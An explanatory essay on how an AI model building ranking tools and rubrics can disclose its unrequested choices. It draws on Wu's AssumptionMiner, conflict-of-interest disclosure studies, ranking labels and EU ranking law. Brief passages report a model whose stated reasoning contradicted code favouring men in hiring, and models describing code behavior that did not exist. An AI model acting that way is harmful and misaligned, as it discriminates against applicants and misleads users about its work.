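> I gave rent, commute and area equal weight because you haven't told me your priorities. This treats a minute off the commute as worth 10 a month in rent, and an extra square metre as worth 12. If the minute is worth only 2 to you and the square metre only 3, flat A comes first instead of C. You can change the weights with the sliders.

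The note contains the choice, the reason for it, a realistic alternative, what the alternative would change, and how to switch. Finding out what the alternative would change takes the most work, because the assistant has to run the tool again, but it lets the user decide in seconds whether the choice deserves their attention. An alternative is realistic if some users would prefer it. "You could put all the weight on area" doesn't help the user much, because few people would do that and flat C would still rank first.

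The reason given for a choice should refer to something the user can check, such as what they did or didn't say in the conversation. A model's account of its own motives is less reliable. For example, one model reasoned about avoiding disadvantage and then wrote a hiring program that gave extra points to men.

Knowing in general that assistants make hidden choices doesn't help users much, so a generic warning won't either. One of the ten people planning trips in a study by Kim and colleagues knew that the assistant would set constraints in the background, but didn't understand "when, where, and how" it did so.

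### Extracting the choices from finished code

A researcher at Michigan Technological University has tested a similar kind of note on computer programs. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, has a language model list the decisions in a program that nobody asked for. An implicit assumption, in this system, meets three conditions:

1. The request doesn't state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
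3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently for some input.

In one example, GPT-4o was asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. Its seven-line answer returned the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, stopped at the first pair it found, and gave an empty list if there was none. The equal weights in the flat tool also meet the three conditions, because the user didn't ask for them, the code applies them, and other weights would also have produced a ranking.

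The system works in five steps:

1. A model reads the request and the finished code, lists every decision that the request didn't require, and names an alternative for each.
2. It turns each decision into a record with a description, a reason, the alternatives, a category, and ratings for confidence and severity.
3. A program searches the code for words from the record and narrows the match to the smallest block of code that fits.
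4. The developer sees the records as coloured cards beside the code, and can confirm or change each one.
5. If the developer changes a record, a model rewrites only the linked block, with five lines of context on either side.

Wu tested this on 180 deliberately vague or incomplete programming tasks with 676 known assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. GPT-4o compiled the assumptions. Wu and another developer then checked the 111 from 30 of the tasks and kept 109.

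The test results use a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's records that are correct, and recall is the share of the known assumptions that the system finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A system that lists just one of four assumptions, correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. The best combination of open models had a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816. But this scoring counts a record as correct if it has the right category, even if it describes a different decision. When the record also had to describe the right decision, F1 fell to 0.66, so the system found roughly 450 of the 676.

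The higher figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the six categories each occur in 75 to 86% of the tasks. A program that listed one assumption from each of those four categories for every task, without reading the code, would make 720 guesses, and about 572 would count as correct. Its F1 would be 2 × 572 / (720 + 676) = 0.82. The figure of 0.66 is therefore the better measure, although it depends on a text-similarity test that agreed with human judgment on only 24 of 30 sample pairs.

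The models are old by late-2026 standards, so current assistants may find more, but someone still has to tell them to look. Programmers would normally explain such decisions in code comments, but when Wu searched only the comments, F1 was 0.08 on the stricter measure.

In an early trial on 30 tasks, Wu also asked a model what it would have asked the developer before writing the code. This scored 0.37, compared with 0.59 for inspecting the finished code, because the questions covered what might matter rather than what the model had decided. An assistant that asks the user about limits and priorities at the start should therefore still inspect the tool at the end.

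### What carries over to a ranking tool

The three conditions carry over to ranking tools, but the third should also require that a reasonable user might prefer the alternative. Without this change, showing totals out of 100 instead of out of 1 would count as an implicit assumption because it makes the code behave differently, even though no user needs a note about it.

The categories don't suit value choices well because they are technical. The four common ones are input checks, error handling, performance and data format, and the two rare ones are storage and security. A rule that counts a blank floor area as zero would fit under input checks, but the weight on commuting doesn't fit any category. Wu's results therefore can't show how well a model would find value choices. They do give a reason not to order notes by how common a problem is, because security decisions appeared in only 3%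 of the tasks but included storing passwords with a method that attackers can break.

Wu's records also have no field for what the alternative would change, only a severity rating of low, medium or high. A ranking tool can include this information, because a script can calculate the winner under the alternative.

Revising a choice can also cause problems. When a developer revised one assumption, Wu's system changed about a quarter of the program's text, while rewriting the program from the new request changed more than half. But 17% of the revised programs no longer compiled, usually because the change had broken code that depended on another assumption. All the rewritten programs compiled. Choices in the flat tool also depend on each other. If the user switches the rent scale from the range of the three flats to fixed end points of 600 and 1,500, and the weights stay equal, the value of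 a minute triples from 10 a month to 30. A "how to switch" button therefore has to adjust the weights too, or warn the user.

An assistant can avoid some of the difficulty by keeping every weight, cut-off, end point and starting value in one block of settings and generating the notes from it. Then the notes can't leave out a number or describe something the tool doesn't do. Wu found models describing behavior that wasn't in the code, for example by reporting that login tokens expired after an hour when the code had no such rule.

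Wu has not yet tested whether these records help developers make better decisions, and nobody appears to have tested similar notes with people choosing between flats or applicants.

### Why telling people may not be enough

Research on conflicts of interest gives a reason to doubt that notes protect people. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. People who knew this still didn't discount the advice enough, and the advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt entitled to exaggerate once they had disclosed, and that they also did it to offset the discounting they expected.

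*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a later version of the experiment. Sah repeated it in 2019 and, like the original researchers, found that advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict of interest was disclosed, while the people receiving the advice discounted it little or no more. Sah's earlier experiments had found some settings in which disclosure made advisers less biased.

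Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, consider why experiments on disclosure have had different results. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratory studies that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, where the bias is often unintentional, they think a conflict of interest is still dangerous after it is disclosed.

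An assistant that uses equal weights to compare three flats has no conflict of interest, because it gains nothing if the user picks flat C. The research applies more directly when an assistant ranks products and its own developer makes one of them. A note saying "One of these companies made me" would be honest, but users would probably still trust the ranking too much. It would be safer to let the user set the weights before seeing any scores, and to take the scores from independent tests.

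Nobody knows whether having to disclose makes a model more biased, as it did the human advisers. A researcher could test this by asking a model for 100 tools with an instruction to disclose the main choices and 100 without it, then comparing which options win under the default settings.

Unintentional bias is the harder problem for assistants, since a model can't disclose a choice it hasn't detected. Adding a second model helps only modestly. Combining two models raised Wu's F1 from 0.774 to 0.816 on the lenient measure, but only from 0.654 to 0.662 on the strict one.

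Many people won't read the notes, and disclosed defaults mostly keep their effect even on people who see the disclosure. These are both reasons to ask users about the most important choices before showing totals. Notes are still useful, because a note beside a slider can help the minority who are unsure about that slider, and one careful colleague who reads a rubric's notes can correct it for everybody. To find out whether a note works, a developer could ask users afterwards, "Which flat would come first if a minute were worth 20 a month to you?" This would show much more than asking whether they found the tool transparent.

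### Notes that stay with the tool

Only the user sees an explanation given in the chat. Suppose a history teacher tells the assistant to ignore spelling, and the assistant writes a rubric with a row called "Grammar, 0 to 10". The teacher passes the rubric to three colleagues, and one of them takes off points for spelling. The assistant could have prevented this by adding a line to that row that said "Score whether the sentences are clear. Ignore spelling, as the teacher asked."

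Each note should also identify who made the choice. Otherwise, colleagues who receive the rubric will assume the teacher chose everything in it, and may hesitate to question a 70% weight that came from the assistant. Two labels are enough, such as "set by the teacher" and "suggested by the assistant, not yet confirmed".

Notes can go out of date as people edit the tool. "A minute is worth 10 a month" stops being true once the user adds flat D, so the tool should calculate such figures from its current settings. Code comments are a poor place for these notes, because someone using a spreadsheet or web page will never open the code.

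### What the people being scored need to know

A note in a hiring rubric informs the graders but not the applicants, who never see the rubric. Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* that whoever produces a ranking is responsible for explaining it. They compare the people affected to shoppers who would need a chemistry lab to find out what is in their food.

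Their software, Ranking Facts, produces a standard label for any ranking. A section called Recipe lists the criteria and weights that the designer chose. Another, called Ingredients, lists the factors most strongly associated with a high rank, which may differ from those in the recipe. In a ranking of computer science departments, the recipe included students' scores on an admissions test, but the top ten departments had about the same scores as the rest, so the test hardly affected the order. The label for the essay rubric discussed earlier would show argument at 70% in the recipe and grammar first among the ingredients.

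Other sections cover how easily the order could change, whether particular groups are underrepresented near the top, and how varied the top ten is. In the example, all ten were large departments.

The label also contains value choices. Its fairness section compares a group's share of the top places with its share of the whole list, which is only one idea of fairness, and uses statistical tests to rate the ranking "fair" or "unfair". These tests often miss real disparities in small groups. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and four men and one woman get the five interviews. A random draw would pick one woman or none about 15% of the time, so the result would be rated fair under the usual 5% threshold. An employer should therefore show applicants the numbers without a verdict. Yang and colleagues demonstrated the software but didn't test whether readers understood the labels.

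EU law already gives some of those who are ranked a right to an explanation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) protects businesses that reach consumers through online marketplaces, app stores and search engines. Its Article 5, which Better Regulation's *Article 5 Ranking* reproduces in the British version, requires marketplaces to set out the "main parameters determining ranking" and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines must publish a similar description in plain language. The regulation's preamble says that if a platform restricts a business, for instance by lowering its rank, the business should get reasons specific enough to judge whether it can challenge the decision, and a chance to clarify the facts. The preamble also says that vague or unspecific terms and conditions don't count as plain language, so a note that "weights are subjective" would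 probably not be enough.

This duty may soon disappear. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Its reason, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, was that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act had superseded the regulation. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, objects that the Digital Markets Act relies on the older regulation to define services such as search engines. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). But the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so none of the package was law by 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The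 regulation was therefore still in force.

Job applicants and prospective tenants get nothing from this regulation, since it protects businesses that sell to consumers. They are in a similar position, though. They depend on a ranking they can't see, and whoever controls it has more power than they do. For the customer-support job, the employer could put this in the advertisement:

> We score applications on experience and a written test, which count equally. We count up to three years of experience, because people learn the job in about that time. We don't use gender, race or age. We interview the five applicants with the highest scores and anyone within 0.05 of fifth place. You can see your scores and correct any mistakes before we decide. You can write to the hiring manager, who is responsible for the decision.

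Before they apply, applicants need to know what was chosen, so that someone with six months' experience can decide whether to prepare harder for the test or look elsewhere. After the decision, a rejected applicant needs their own scores and the reason for the result, but has no claim to other people's scores.

Writing down the reason for a decision can also reveal that the decision was poor. In the earlier example, the applicant with two years' experience scored 0.78 and lost to one with 0.80. An honest explanation to that applicant would be, "You would have come first if the test had counted for 53% instead of 50%." If the employer would be embarrassed to send that explanation, they should probably interview both applicants.

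Employers may worry that applicants will game a published rubric. Whether this matters depends on the criterion. The employer gains if applicants respond by getting better at answering customers' questions. But if they can raise their scores by repeating keywords in a cover letter, the criterion was a bad proxy for skill, and keeping it secret only rewards applicants who guess it. The employer can publish what a test measures and how much it counts while keeping the questions secret.

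An assistant that writes a hiring rubric works for the employer and has no way to reach the applicants. It can, unasked, draft a notice explaining to them how they will be scored, and put it in the same file as the rubric so that the employer has to decide what to do with it. The assistant should not write a false notice. For example, if the rubric rejects everyone without a degree, it shouldn't help the employer tell applicants that each application is considered as a whole.

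### A worked answer for the three flats

The flats need a much shorter explanation. Flat C won most of the random draws, but the user needs to know when A or B would be better. A good reply to the original request could be:

> This tool compares your three flats. Two things could change which one comes first: what counts, and what time and space are worth to you. I used rent, commute and floor area because all three listings give them. A rent limit of 1,000 would leave only A, and a commute limit of 30 minutes would leave only B. Would anything rule a flat out, or have I missed anything important? I left the boxes for the value of time and space empty because you haven't told me what to put there. You can enter what you would pay each month to cut a minute from the commute and to have one more square metre. If a square metre is worth 3 to you, A comes first when a minute is worth 2, C when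 it's worth 8 and B when it's worth 20. The "Choices" tab lists the other things I decided.

The tool uses prices in place of weights:

adjusted rent = rent + (price of a minute × commute) − (price of a square metre × area)

The flat with the lowest adjusted rent comes first. On straight scales this gives the same order as weighted scores, but it needs no weights or end points, and adding an expensive flat D can't change the order of the others. These are the results for the prices in the message, with a square metre at 3:

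| Flat | At 2 a minute | At 8 a minute | At 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 865 | 1,165 | 1,765 |
| B | 1,090 | 1,210 | 1,450 |
| C | 910 | 1,120 | 1,540 |

The tool shows only the rents, commutes and areas until the user has filled in both boxes, so no default ranking can influence what they enter. The three sample prices might influence them, but probably less than a single price would, because each leads to a different winner. Beside the first box, the tool also shows the user's figure as an hourly rate, which is about 11 for a price of 8 a minute.

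Suppose the user enters 8 and 3. The Choices tab then contains this record:

| Choice | Reason | Alternative | What it would change | How to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | You haven't named any | A rent limit of 1,000 | Only A would remain | Fill in the limits row |
| Advertised rent, without bills | The listings don't mention bills | Add the bills | A would beat C if C's bills were over 45 a month higher | Fill in the bills column |
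| Every minute costs the same | You haven't said otherwise | Treat any commute over 30 minutes like one of 50 | A would come first | Tick "long commutes are equally bad" |
| Gaps under 20 a month count as close | They are small next to these rents | Gaps under 50 | A and C would count as close | Change the 20 |

The fourth column updates when the user changes a price. If the user forwards the file to a flatmate, the record goes with it.

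### A note that is too long

An assistant could put all of this in the message and help the user less:

> This ranking is only a guide and depends on the listings, which also supply the floor areas. The tool rounds adjusted rents to whole numbers. Commuting times are one way on a normal working day. The tool prices every minute of commuting at 8 a month and every square metre at 3, and other prices may give different results. Tied flats stay in the order you pasted them, and gaps under 20 count as close. The figures exclude bills, deposits, agency fees and moving costs. You may also wish to consider light, noise, transport and the length of the lease. It is always best to view a property before signing.

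Everything in it is true, but the price of a minute, which could change the winner, appears between the floor areas and the rule for ties, and the user isn't told that B would win at 20. Someone who stops after the first two sentences has read only about guidance and rounding. The assistant should start with the price and say that B would win at 20, put the bills in the record, and leave out the rounding.

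### A checklist

These questions apply to any decision aid that an assistant builds, and someone who didn't build it can check the answers.

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Does the message cover the choices most likely to change the result? | Change each setting and see which ones change first place |
| Is the stated effect of each alternative correct? | Switch to the alternative and compare |
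| Did the assistant ask first where a mistake would be serious or hard to spot? | Work out who would lose from a wrong result, and whether they would find out |
| Do the notes match the tool? | Compare them with every number in the settings |
| Does the file make sense without the chat? | Give it to someone else and ask what would put another option first |
| Is every note worth reading? | Ask whether anyone would decide differently without it |
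| Do the people being scored know the rules in time to act? | Read what they receive before they apply, and look for the criteria, the cut-offs and a way to correct mistakes |

The last question doesn't apply to the flats, but it should come first for a hiring rubric because the applicants can't run any of the other checks themselves.
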